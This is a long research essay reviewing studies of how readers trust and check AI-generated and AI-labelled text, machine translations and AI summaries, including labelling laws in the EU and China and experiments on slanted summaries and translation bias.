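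Readers also assume that little work went into a text labelled as AI-written. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers guessed that a short story had taken about 148 minutes to write when it was labelled human, 6 minutes when it was labelled AI, and 75 minutes when it had no label. The publisher's reason for using AI can matter too. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Li and Lu found that people responded better to AI-generated news pictures when the reason given was privacy rather than cost.

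None of these inferences is about bias, so a reader could rate a text lower because of them and still think the AI is neutral. This may be why the label in Toff and Simon's study damaged the outlet's reputation but not the article's.

Topic might explain some of the disagreement between older and newer studies. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle note that research on automated news has mostly used subjects full of numbers, such as weather, earthquakes and company results. These subjects leave little room for interpretation, so readers want accuracy and objectivity, which they also expect from a machine. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 74% of people preferred human journalists for politics and current affairs, but only 31% did for sport.

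Survey preferences don't show how people react to an actual article. In an experiment by Morosoli and colleagues, 207 people found news less credible when the label named AI rather than a journalist, whatever the topic. The AI label made them less willing to share the news only when it was political. It did not make them feel more manipulated, which is some evidence that they didn't take it as a sign of hidden motives.

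The biggest difference may be between judging a label and using a tool. A reader who sees an AI label learns that somebody else used AI, perhaps to save effort to the reader's disadvantage. Ruth opened the chatbot herself because she wanted a summary and had ten minutes, so she is more like the Osaka students, who were getting help with a task of their own.

Fu and Hanaki have since compared ChatGPT and fellow students with linguistic experts, and found that people also relied more on the experts than on their peers. This suggests that the students preferred advisers who seemed to know more, and that a machine's impartiality mattered little or not at all. The experiment doesn't show whether someone like Ruth would check a chatbot's summary less than an expert's.

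Experiments that assign the label can't measure the effect of choosing the tool. Letting readers choose would create another problem, because those who pick the chatbot probably differ from those who pick the journalist. An experimenter could ask readers which source they prefer, then give half of them that source and half the other, with the same slanted summary under both names. Comparing how often they opened the article would separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the name.

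### What the labelling rules require

Both the EU and China have made AI labels compulsory for some text. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Prajod and colleagues note that the Act leaves most uses of AI in journalism to self-regulation. The Act also requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

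China's labelling rules have been in force since 1 September 2025. Companies whose services generate text must add a notice that readers can see and put hidden marks in the files' metadata. Platforms must check for these marks and add their own notices to posts that contain or appear to contain AI-generated material.

Because of the European exception, labelled text will often be text that nobody reviewed, as Altay and Gilardi's readers assumed. A publisher that reviews its AI drafts and discloses them voluntarily may therefore lose readers' trust. More than 80% of Toff and Simon's participants wanted news organizations to disclose their use of AI, but they trusted an outlet less when it did. In Prajod and colleagues' small experiment, people said they would subscribe after half of the sessions without a notice, but after only 28% of those with a detailed one. The detailed notices promised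 human review, and most participants preferred them to a single line. Publishers therefore have a commercial reason to rely on the exception and not disclose their use of AI.

China's visible notices will appear on a lot of accurate material, and the evidence so far suggests they will make people doubt it a little. If the Weibo result holds up, they will also make some falsehoods more believable, which would be a poor outcome for a measure partly meant to protect people from misinformation. That result should be easy to retest now that the notices are familiar.

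A list of sources might encourage more checking than either notice. Toff and Simon found that the loss of trust largely disappeared when the article ended with links to the reports behind it. They did not record whether anyone clicked the links, so readers may have taken the list as a sign of quality and checked nothing. Neither set of rules requires a warning that the AI may be biased.

Ruth works in Leeds, outside the EU, but the Act would do little for her even if she worked in Leipzig. She already knows that a machine translated and summarized the article, and a notice saying so would not tell her about the works council. If she forwarded the four sentences to her business partner, he might not know that AI wrote them. The duty to disclose covers text published for the public, so she could send them without a label.

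## Machine translation: who can check it and who does

Ruth missed *eventuell* because she can't read German. Most people who use a translation can't read the original either, so those who most need to check it are the least able to. The effects of the neutrality assumption are therefore hard to detect in translation, because a belief about machines can reduce checking only among people who would otherwise have checked.

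Researchers judge translations by fluency, which is how naturally a translation reads, and adequacy, which is how fully it keeps the meaning of the original. Ruth can judge only the fluency of an English sentence, and "the mill will eventually close" is fluent. A clumsy sentence might have made her doubt the translation. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which clumsy wording lowered people's trust in machine translation more than lost meaning did. People also used fluency as a guide to overall quality. This was reasonable when the systems that lost meaning also wrote badly. Current language models write fluently whether or not they have the meaning right, so a fluent sentence is now weak evidence of an accurate translation.

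### Translators at work

Translators can compare a translation with its source, and checking is part of their job. An experimenter can give them all the same translation, vary whether they are told a person or a machine produced it, and count their corrections.

In *Do translator trainees trust machine translation?* (2019), Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues gave 47 master's students in translation at the University of Bologna a machine translation of two Italian course descriptions, in chemistry and pharmacy. They told 24 students that a human had translated it and 23 that a machine had. The text had 60 sentences, and the researchers had adjusted it so that half contained a mistake. The students had to make it fit for publication without changing more than necessary.

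| Estimated edits per 100 words | Told "human" | Told "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Faulty sentences | 25.4 | 23.6 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they edited or how fast they worked. In the table, students who believed a machine had made the translation changed faulty sentences slightly less and correct ones slightly more, as hypothesized. These differences could easily be due to chance, but 47 students are too few to rule out a modest effect.

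Scansani and colleagues then looked at individual sentences where the groups differed most. One had a wrong chemical term and a singular that should have been plural. Of the students told that the translation was human, 58.3% (14 of 24) fixed both faults, compared with 34.8% (8 of 23) of those told it was machine translation. The researchers chose this sentence for its large gap, so it is only an illustration. Another sentence lacked only the word "examination" at the end. Here 54% of the students in the "human" group also rewrote other parts, while few in the "machine" group made unnecessary changes. If the human label had any effect, it may have encouraged students to change more, whether or not the sentence needed it.

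A more basic limitation for Ruth's case is that none of the mistakes in the experiment lost the meaning of the Italian. Three evaluators had judged every sentence beforehand. The students were correcting terms and grammar, so their edits don't show whether a machine label would make a translator overlook a mistranslated *eventuell*.

Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation...*, let students form their own beliefs about the source. Sixteen Chinese students each revised two short English translations, one of a news text about China's Belt and Road Initiative and one of a literary essay about time. Each student got a human version of one text and a machine version of the other, without knowing which was which. All the translations had eight errors of equal total seriousness. The students guessed who had made each one and then corrected it. Li and Daems scored the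 result as

revision quality = (errors corrected − errors introduced) / total errors

with serious errors counting double. A perfect revision scores 1, and a revision that does as much harm as good scores 0.

| Text | Score if the student thought a human had translated it | Score if the student thought a machine had |
|---|---|---|
| News, machine translation | 0.29 (1 student) | 0.20 (7 students) |
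| News, human translation | 0.20 (4 students) | 0.04 (4 students) |
| Essay, machine translation | 0.29 (2 students) | 0.30 (6 students) |
| Essay, human translation | 0.01 (8 students) | no students |

With the news text, students did better when they thought they were correcting a person, as the hypothesis predicts. But one of the two comparisons depends on a single student, and the other compares two groups of four. The students also decided for themselves whether they were correcting a person or a machine, so those who were good at recognizing human work may have been better revisers anyway.

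Students who were given the same machine translation of the essay revised it equally well whatever they believed about its source. Li and Daems nevertheless conclude that students revised the essay better when they believed it was machine-translated. The machine translation got much better revisions than the human one (0.30 against 0.01), a difference too large to be due to chance. But the two translations were different, and the machine's had twice as many errors of meaning, which Li and Daems think are easier to spot than errors of style.

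Li and Daems describe a 2020 experiment that gives better evidence for the hypothesis. Joke Daems and Lieve Macken misled some professional translators about whether they were correcting a human or a machine translation. The translators made the most changes to machine translations they thought were human, and these texts also improved the most. So professionals who knew they were correcting machine output left mistakes in it that they would have corrected in a colleague's work.

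A belief that machines are neutral is an unlikely reason for translators to correct machine output less thoroughly. Translators call correcting a machine's output "post-editing" and correcting a person's work "revision," and treat them as different jobs. Post-editing is supposed to be quick, because the client used a machine to save time. A translator told that a job is post-editing may therefore stop when the text is good enough, even if she thinks poorly of machines. An experimenter could test this by giving translators the same instructions and pay under both labels.

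People outside the translation trade tend to be more critical of a translation when it is labelled as machine-made. In *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, Asscher and Glikson (2021) asked 284 people to judge a translation for an immigrant worker dealing with someone more powerful. People who thought a machine had made it rated the same translation as less accurate, less reliable and less likely to help the worker. Translators and non-translators shared this bias. People who rated the translation lower also wanted more strongly to step in and change the message.

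This is the opposite of what the simple hypothesis predicts, but it fits the negative half of the machine heuristic, since the situation seems to call for tact and judgement. But wanting to change a message is different from checking whether it is right, and someone who softens an immigrant's words because a machine translated them could easily make the translation less accurate.

### Readers who have no way to check

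The study by Xiao and colleagues tested ordinary readers at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors retraced a fictional Spanish speaker's steps to help her find something she had lost. They saw four short messages from her, each in Spanish with an English translation beside it. For each message, they said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place she described, and rated their confidence. Then they learned whether they had chosen the right picture.

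The first and last translations were correct. The two in the middle had errors, and each visitor got one of three kinds:

- clumsy English that did not affect the choice of picture
- lost meaning that did not affect the choice
- lost meaning that pointed to the wrong picture

In one message of the last kind, the woman wrote that she stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages". One picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the other showed a wall of sticky notes with writing on them.

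The final sample was 452 people. The 36 who knew Spanish well noticed all three kinds of error. The 353 who knew some noticed clumsy English but not lost meaning, and the 63 who knew none did not reliably notice any errors. When the translation was misleading, the two groups with weaker Spanish chose the wrong picture more often, but those who knew Spanish well did not.

Surprisingly, people who knew no Spanish missed the clumsy English. "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" is odd whatever the original was, and English speakers had noticed such faults when the researchers tried out the materials. The visitors may have blamed the oddness on the woman or on Spanish, but the researchers did not test this. The group had only 63 people, so the study could also have missed a weak ability to spot errors.

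Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who knew no Spanish relied on bad translations mainly because they couldn't judge them, not because they assumed the translations were correct. People who knew less Spanish were also less confident in their choices. Visitors who chose the wrong pictures because of misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but they didn't know enough Spanish for the comparison to help.

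The museum result is evidence that belief in neutrality doesn't by itself explain who catches errors. Everyone in the museum used the same machine, and whether they caught its errors depended on how much Spanish they knew. Someone who doesn't know the language will miss a mistranslated verb whether they believe machines are impartial or biased. In the checking inequality, their check has almost no chance of finding the fault. Following the translation may then be their best choice, since the visitors had to pick a picture and the English was their only clue.

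The study does not completely rule out the neutrality assumption. Xiao and colleagues did not ask visitors whether they thought the translator was fair, and they had no group that believed a person had translated the messages. Visitors described their method by choosing one of three options, which gives only a rough record of what they did. A message about where somebody left her belongings also has no opposing sides for a translator to favor.

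The study also suggests that people learn from errors only when they notice them or suffer the consequences. Afterwards, visitors rated how willing they were to use the translator again on a five-point scale. Those who had seen harmless losses of meaning averaged 3.00, those misled by lost meaning 2.90, and those who had seen clumsy English 2.81. The differences are small, but harmless clumsiness put visitors off at least as much as errors that sent them to the wrong place. Ruth might therefore stop using a translator that writes awkwardly but keep using one that mistranslates *eventuell*.

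### When the reader can see the original

If language were the only obstacle to checking a translation, readers who understand both versions should easily notice when something is left out. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* with 306 people, nearly all native English speakers. Participants used what they thought was a working translator that turned English into Chinese and back into English. They saw the original and the result side by side and rated the quality of the translation compared with the original on a seven-point scale.

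The researchers had in fact prepared the results beforehand. One version was a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase that was meant to be easy to read and dropped or simplified a good deal. In the other, a researcher had restored much of the missing content. Some participants read two simple stories, and others read two passages from a nineteenth-century translation of the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius.

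| Average quality rating (1 to 7) | Easy-to-read version | More faithful version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | 5.21 | 5.23 |

Readers of the simple stories rated the more faithful version about 0.6 points higher. Readers of the *Meditations* rated the two versions almost identically, although the easy version had lost far more of the original. Of all the content words in the original and the easy version taken together, only about 14% appeared in both, compared with 45% for the more faithful version. This difference showed up in automatic measures of translation quality but not in the readers' ratings.

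Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, meaning that readers can have the evidence in front of them and still be unable to use it. Comparing a difficult text with its paraphrase takes effort, and readers have little reason to do it when the paraphrase is smooth. But they may also have noticed the missing content and forgiven it, because the easy version of a 72-word sentence about virtue is more useful to them. A single rating of "overall quality" can't distinguish readers who missed the omission from those who accepted it.

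The design has other weaknesses. The stories and the *Meditations* differ in age, subject and length as well as difficulty, and there were only two texts of each kind. Mao and colleagues collected the ratings of the two versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, when people were quickly getting used to AI, so the comparison between versions was not randomized. All the participants thought they were rating a machine, so the study doesn't show whether they would have read a human translator's work more closely.

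This matters for proposals to help readers by showing them the original. Ruth's article, about energy prices and order books, was harder to read than a story about a village. Even if she read German, she could have both versions on her screen and not notice that "possibly" had become "eventually".

### Good prose passes for human

The hypothesis assumes that readers notice a machine was involved, but with good translations they often can't tell. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 people who read between 12 and 120 books a year and gave them the openings of 15 recent novels, written in French, Polish and Japanese, in two English translations. One was the published translation by a professional, and the other came from a system in which two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, drafted, reviewed and revised the text. Each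 opening was about 8,000 words long, and two people read each one.

After reading one version, readers guessed whether a human or a machine had translated it, and they were right in 34 of 60 cases, a result chance could explain. After reading both versions of a book, they identified the machine's in 17 of 30 cases. Even when they felt very or extremely confident, they were wrong in 8 of 20 guesses. Some readers relied on popular ideas about AI, such as that it uses many dashes or avoids swearing. One reader attributed a translation from French to the machine because it had French sentence structure, but a person had written it.

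Readers couldn't identify the human translation, but they liked it somewhat better. They preferred it in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, which could be chance, and in 522 of 772 comparisons of passages of about 300 words, which is very unlikely to be chance. The machine translation was also more uneven in quality. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 41.7% of its passages, compared with 11.9% of the human translator's.

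In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers believed that the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 in which they preferred the machine's. They probably liked a version and then assumed a person had written it, though some may have first suspected that a version was the machine's and disliked it for that reason. In the labelling experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Haverals and Martin, readers favoured whatever was labelled as human. Ferstler and colleagues' readers had no labels and seem to have decided for themselves which version was human.

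If readers assume that good prose is human and bad prose is machine-made, an unlabelled machine translation will rarely benefit from a belief that machines are impartial, because readers who like it will think a person translated it. They will be suspicious of awkward sentences, even accurate ones, and overlook fluent sentences that have lost the original meaning. Ferstler and colleagues' readers never saw the originals, so they might well have praised a vivid phrase that the novelist did not write. The texts were also novels, which people read for pleasure, and someone reading a translated contract may be more careful.

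### Slant in translation

A translation can be biased without containing an obvious mistake. In an example from *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025), a Russian text described a building on a riverbank. The reference translation called it a "church", but the AI model Llama 3.1 translated it as "temple". Human annotators flagged the change as religious bias. Someone reading only the English version would see nothing wrong.

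One odd word in a translation is an error, but a translator is slanted only if its errors consistently lean one way. *Biases in Translation* (2026) proposes a way to tell error from slant in a text's stance, meaning whether it is for or against something. It uses two standard statistical tests. One of them, McNemar's test, counts the texts that changed sides in each direction and checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance. Suppose 20 of 100 articles about a strike change sides in translation. If 10 become friendlier to the strikers and 10 less friendly, the translator is unreliable but not slanted. If 18 become less friendly and 2 friendlier, it is slanted.

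Evidence of consistent slant is mixed. *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023) tested whether three translation systems made texts in five languages more positive or negative, and found shifts but none consistent enough to call a bias. Those systems are older than the language models that many people now use to translate. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) cites two newer studies of politics. Levit and colleagues (2025) found that translations from Hebrew into English leaned left and translations from English into Hebrew leaned right, though not in every model. Smirnov (2026) found that a contested document by civil society groups sounded more or less legitimate depending on whether the model translated it from Russian or from Ukrainian.

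The largest study, Lerner and Yvon's *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025), tested how well five language models translate different politicians. The models translated sentences from European Parliament speeches between all 420 pairs of 21 languages, and Lerner and Yvon used automatic quality measures to compare the results with the Parliament's own translations. For each language pair, they ranked the eight political groups by how well the model had translated their speeches, from 0 points for the worst-translated group to 7 for the best. A model that treated all groups alike would give each an average of 3.5.

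The table shows the averages for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Word overlap measures how closely a translation matches the wording of the official one, and estimated quality comes from a separate model trained to predict human ratings.

| Political group, roughly from left to right | Points for word overlap | Points for estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left–Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
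| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens–European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members outside any group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The models did best with the three big groups near the centre and worst with the furthest left and with members who belonged to no group. Overall, they favoured neither the left nor the right. All five models, made by three different companies, had much the same pattern, so comparing two of them would not reveal it. Groups talk about different subjects, some of which are harder to translate, but Lerner and Yvon found that a speaker's group mattered separately from the topic.

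The points exaggerate the size of the gap, because the last group gets 0 however close it is to the others. In translations into English, the same model's word-overlap score was 39.8 out of 100 for the furthest left group and 41.6 for the Socialists and Democrats. Nobody would notice that difference in a single speech, and it is one of quality, which doesn't mean the model turned anyone's speech against them. But someone who followed the Parliament through machine translation for a year would keep reading slightly worse translations of the outsiders' speeches, and the effect wouldn't average out.

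Gorovaia and colleagues found that models made political choices without being asked to. They gave eight models a recipe and requested a translation into the language of the "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. Their requests, written in 17 languages, produced 15,680 responses. Every model tended to choose Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and Arabic when it was in Hebrew. Some models gave reasons, often about war or occupation, and others did not. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most likely to ask which language the user meant. Few people will make such a request, and the models may only have repeated the most common associations in their training texts. Still, a user who got a recipe in Russian without explanation would have no sign that the model had chosen which country to treat as the enemy.

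Researchers have observed people working on only one kind of slant, gender. In English, "the doctor" can be a man or a woman, but a translation into Italian or many other languages has to be masculine or feminine, and translation systems tend to use the masculine. For *What the Harm?* (2024), Savoldi, Papi and colleagues had about 90 people correct the gender in machine translations. Correcting texts about women took significantly more time and more edits than correcting texts about men, and would therefore cost more. The participants knew that they were looking for gender errors, so the study measures how much work it takes to correct this slant, not whether readers notice it.

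None of these studies tested whether ordinary readers would notice a slanted translation, and there seems to be no direct test with political texts. Al Sharou and Moorkens (2024), in *Transitude*, describe a project on how machine translation on social media may distort a writer's intention and sentiment, and so affect the opinions of users, including refugees in Ireland. Their paper has no results on whether readers check translations.

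The missing experiment would give the same slanted translation to readers who know the original language and readers who don't, labelled as a human's work for some and a machine's for others. Readers who know the language could show whether believing that the machine is neutral makes them check the translation against the original less. The others can only decide how far to believe the text. If Ruth suspected the translator of favouring the owners, she might discount everything it wrote about energy prices, including what was true, and she still wouldn't know what the German said.

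### The argument over labels

Canada's government issued guidance in 2023 that its institutions should tell people when AI generates the messages they receive, but did not specify whether this covered translations. In *Should Machine Translation be Labelled as AI-Generated Content?*, a position paper from Canada's National Research Council, Simard argues that it should, because translation takes intelligence when people do it and the software is now much the same as, or identical to, the software behind chatbots. Simard rejects the view, held by many people in the field, that machine translation is a neutral channel for something a person wrote.

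His first argument is that similar methods bring similar risks. This is the weaker part of the case, because a translation has an original that somebody can compare it with, and a chatbot's answer often has nothing of the kind. His examples of harm are more persuasive:

- Police arrested a man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew.
- Instagram's translation added the word "terrorist" to the profiles of some Palestinian users.
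- American immigration authorities mishandled asylum applications because they relied too much on machine translation.
- Systems that American doctors use with patients made errors in medical documents, some of which could have caused harm.

These cases show that translation errors can be serious, but not that labeling the text as machine-translated would have prevented them. Simard does not say whether the police or Instagram's users saw such a label. The doctors and immigration officials presumably knew that a machine had translated the text, since they or their employers had chosen the tool.

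Simard proposes a short label stating that AI translated the text from a named language, with a link to more information. The linked page could give the original, the name of the system, the date of the translation and a warning about the risks. Knowing the source language may alert readers to particular kinds of mistake, and the date matters because older systems were worse. Simard prefers a visible label to a watermark, a pattern that software can detect, because readers can't see a watermark. A watermark can also survive a human translator's corrections, so a text might still count as machine-made after a person had checked and rewritten it.

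Labelling machine translations would probably lower people's opinion of good translations along with bad ones, since Asscher and Glikson's participants thought less of an identical translation when they believed a machine had made it. An immigrant who depends on a machine to speak to an official could lose credibility even when the translation is good. Simard would reply that readers can't use their judgement about machine translation unless they know they are reading it. Readers would also have some reason for caution. He cites a 2021 comparison in which the best systems were more than three times as likely as professional translators to get a word or phrase wrong, even between English and German, though the gap has probably narrowed since.

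Xiao and colleagues' visitors are a problem for both sides of the argument. They knew they were using a machine translator, but knowing this didn't help those who had no Spanish. They would have learned nothing new from a bare notice. A link to the original is more promising, because readers can send the text to someone who knows the language. Ruth, for example, could forward one German sentence to the mill's sales office and ask what it means. No experiment in this area has tested whether readers would follow such a link, and students rarely opened the references in AI answers, which is not encouraging.

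How much a label helps would also depend on the reader's situation. A business partner who receives a translated article by email may not know that a machine translated it, and a label could lead him to ask. A doctor who uses a phone to talk to a patient already knows that a machine is translating, and needs an interpreter or some way to test the translation without one.

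## AI summaries: slant that passes a fact-check

Summaries leave much more room for slant than translations do, because a summarizer omits most of the original's sentences, while a translator has to do something with every one. People who can read a summary can usually read its source too. If they accept a slanted summary, inability to check it is a less likely reason than it would be with a translation, so an experiment has a better chance of detecting the assumption that machines are neutral.

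### How a true summary leans

Suppose the German newspaper prints a second article about the mill, and Ruth has it in perfect English:

> The supervisory board met on Tuesday and put off until June its decision on whether to close the mill. The owners said that energy costs had risen by 40% in two years. The works council said that the mill had made a profit in both years and that 30% of its orders now went to the owners' plant in Poland. About 200 people demonstrated against closure. Police closed the road for an hour and took the names of two demonstrators. The newspaper asked 60 customers whether they were thinking of changing supplier; 33 said yes and 27 said no.

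Here is one accurate summary:

> Energy costs at the paper mill have risen by 40% in two years, the owners explained, and the board will decide in June whether to close it. The works council claims that the mill made a profit. Police took names at a demonstration. More than half of the customers surveyed are thinking of leaving.

And here is another:

> The paper mill made a profit in each of the past two years, the works council pointed out, and 30% of its orders now go to the owners' plant in Poland. The owners blame energy costs. The board has put off its decision until June. Nearly half of the customers surveyed are not thinking of leaving.

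The first summary mentions the police and leaves out the Polish plant, and the second does the reverse. Each opens with the facts that one side would choose. In the first, the owners *explain* and the works council *claims*, while in the second, the works council *points out* and the owners *blame*. A strict fact-checker might query "pointed out", which implies that the works council is right, but would find little else to correct. The survey also suggests either an exodus or loyalty, depending on which of two true numbers the reader sees.

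A summary could also include "customers are thinking of leaving" but leave out the newspaper's sample size of 60. This overgeneralization is on the border between slant and error, because the sentence is true of 33 customers but most readers will take it to be about customers in general.

Language models have often slanted their summaries of scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals did, even when the instructions asked for accuracy, and DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* adds that the models often changed a cautious past tense to a sweeping present, as in changing "the drug worked" to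 "the drug works". The newer models tended to do worse than the older ones, though all ten date from early 2025 or before. This overgeneralization counts as slant because it consistently favours stronger findings, even though it favours no party.

Tone is easier to measure. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the class changed in 21.86% of summaries. As with translations, a change is a sign of slant only if the changes mostly go one way. Adding up the paper's figures by direction gives this:

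| Model | Reviews: summary more negative | Reviews: summary more positive | Interviews: summary more negative | Interviews: summary more positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.1% | 7.9% | 10.6% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3% | 7.6% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.8% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 16.4% |

Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to play down praise in product reviews, but this is clear only for Phi-3 Mini, the one model with a strong lean. The other three changed the tone of about one review in seven, about equally often in each direction, so they were more unreliable than slanted. All four models are also small or old.

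It can be hard to say whether a change of tone is a fault. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer calls a Samsung tablet fun and useful, praises its speed and looks, complains about storage and battery, and sends it back. GPT-3.5's summary leaves out most of the praise and keeps the complaints and the return. The classifier rated the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but a shopper could reasonably think the return was the most important part of the review.

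The paper also found that 5.94% of summaries resembled the first third of their source clearly more than the middle third. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), gives 10.12%. A summary may therefore leave out a reviewer's main complaint if it comes late in a long review. But many writers put the important things first, and without human summaries of the same texts it's hard to know how much resemblance to the opening is too much.

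Asking the model to be fair did little. Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to be unbiased, leave nothing out and keep the tone. The tone changed in 15.2% of its review summaries with this instruction and 14.5% without it, and in 21.0% of its interview summaries with it and 21.9% without it. A more specific instruction may work better. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) studied events that Wikipedia's language editions describe in conflicting ways, such as a war described as a heroic defence in one language and a failed rebellion in another. With ordinary instructions, models tried to settle the conflict by picking a side. When the researchers told them to preserve the disagreement, their summaries got perfect ratings for neutrality. But a user can only ask for this if they know there is a disagreement, and Ruth didn't know.

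### History from GPT-4o and from Wikipedia

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether this kind of slant changes what readers think. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events. In the Seattle General Strike of 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In a series of protests in 1968, student groups called on universities to teach the history and culture of ethnic minorities.

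Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers told to act as a historian and teacher. For two other groups, the researchers first gave the model liberal or conservative survey answers to adopt as its own opinions. They kept all the summaries factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

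| What participants read | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved the average by 0.1, the equivalent of one reader in ten moving one step along the scale and nobody else moving. Karell calls the effects modest in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. He thinks the study found an effect because few people know these events, and that summaries of well-known ones such as the September 11 attacks would probably have had none. He also suggests that small effects may add up over many uses. A lean that always goes the same way doesn't average out, as the example of 25 summaries about the mill illustrated,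 but nobody has tested whether opinions keep moving.

The result for the default summaries is less solid than the others. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers, the default summaries had no detectable effect on any group. Smaller groups make effects harder to detect, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect. The liberal framing moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives, moving them by 0.17 points.

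The experiment also had no group that read nothing. GPT-4o's readers ended up more liberal than Wikipedia's, but we can't tell whether GPT-4o moved its readers to the left or Wikipedia moved its readers to the right. The disagreements between Wikipedia's language editions are a reason not to treat it as neutral. Shu and colleagues have some separate evidence about the model, since GPT-4o also tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way when they gave it simpler instructions.

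### Did the readers know that AI wrote it?

Shu and colleagues do not mention in their main text whether they told readers who had written the accounts. A companion paper on memory by the same team, *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), probably has the answer. It used the same two events and the same four kinds of account, and also had a final sample of 1,912, so the two papers very probably describe the same people. In the memory study, the researchers told a random half of the participants, in a paragraph before each text, whether AI or a human had written it.

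Participants answered three factual questions about each event, and every version contained the answers. Readers of the default AI summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than readers of Wikipedia, a fairly large difference. An earlier study of 193 people found the same advantage over a blog post by historians, but its researchers had given ChatGPT the questions and answers and told it to cover them. The AI texts had shorter sentences and scored as easier to read, which may be why people remembered more.

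Labelling a summary as AI-written made no detectable difference to recall, although readers who knew they had an AI summary did slightly better than those who didn't. Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries both remembered more facts than readers of Wikipedia, so pupils given either slanted version would have got better marks on a history quiz than pupils given Wikipedia. Readers of the conservative summaries did slightly better than readers of the default and liberal ones.

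Neither paper's main text reports whether the slanted summaries moved opinions more or less among people who knew that AI had written them, which is the comparison that bears on neutrality. That comparison would not settle much anyway, because dividing 1,912 people by four accounts and two labelling conditions leaves about 240 in each group. With groups that size, the researchers could reliably detect the label's effect only if it changed the gap between the liberal and conservative versions by at least about 0.36 standard deviations. The whole gap was about 0.4, so a label that halved the effect of the slant would probably have gone unnoticed.

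Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which those who learned about a topic from chatbot summaries had shallower knowledge and offered fewer concrete facts than those who used web search. This is compatible with the better recall from AI summaries that Karell and colleagues found, because they compared two short texts of similar length and asked questions straight away. People who search the web choose what to open and have to reconcile what they find, which takes some of the same effort as checking.

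### One-sided summaries of balanced results

Readers of the history summaries had no source to check. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the sources were on the same page as the summary. The researchers showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of these results, at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

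The summaries contained only information from the results, but they still influenced readers. Compared with a page without a summary, summaries of the benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and summaries of the harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Both effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of the harms also reduced willingness to consume the product and support on the policy question by about 0.35 points each. Summaries of the benefits had no clear effect on either. Putting a summary of the harms at the top rather than in the middle made attitudes another 0.26 points less favourable.

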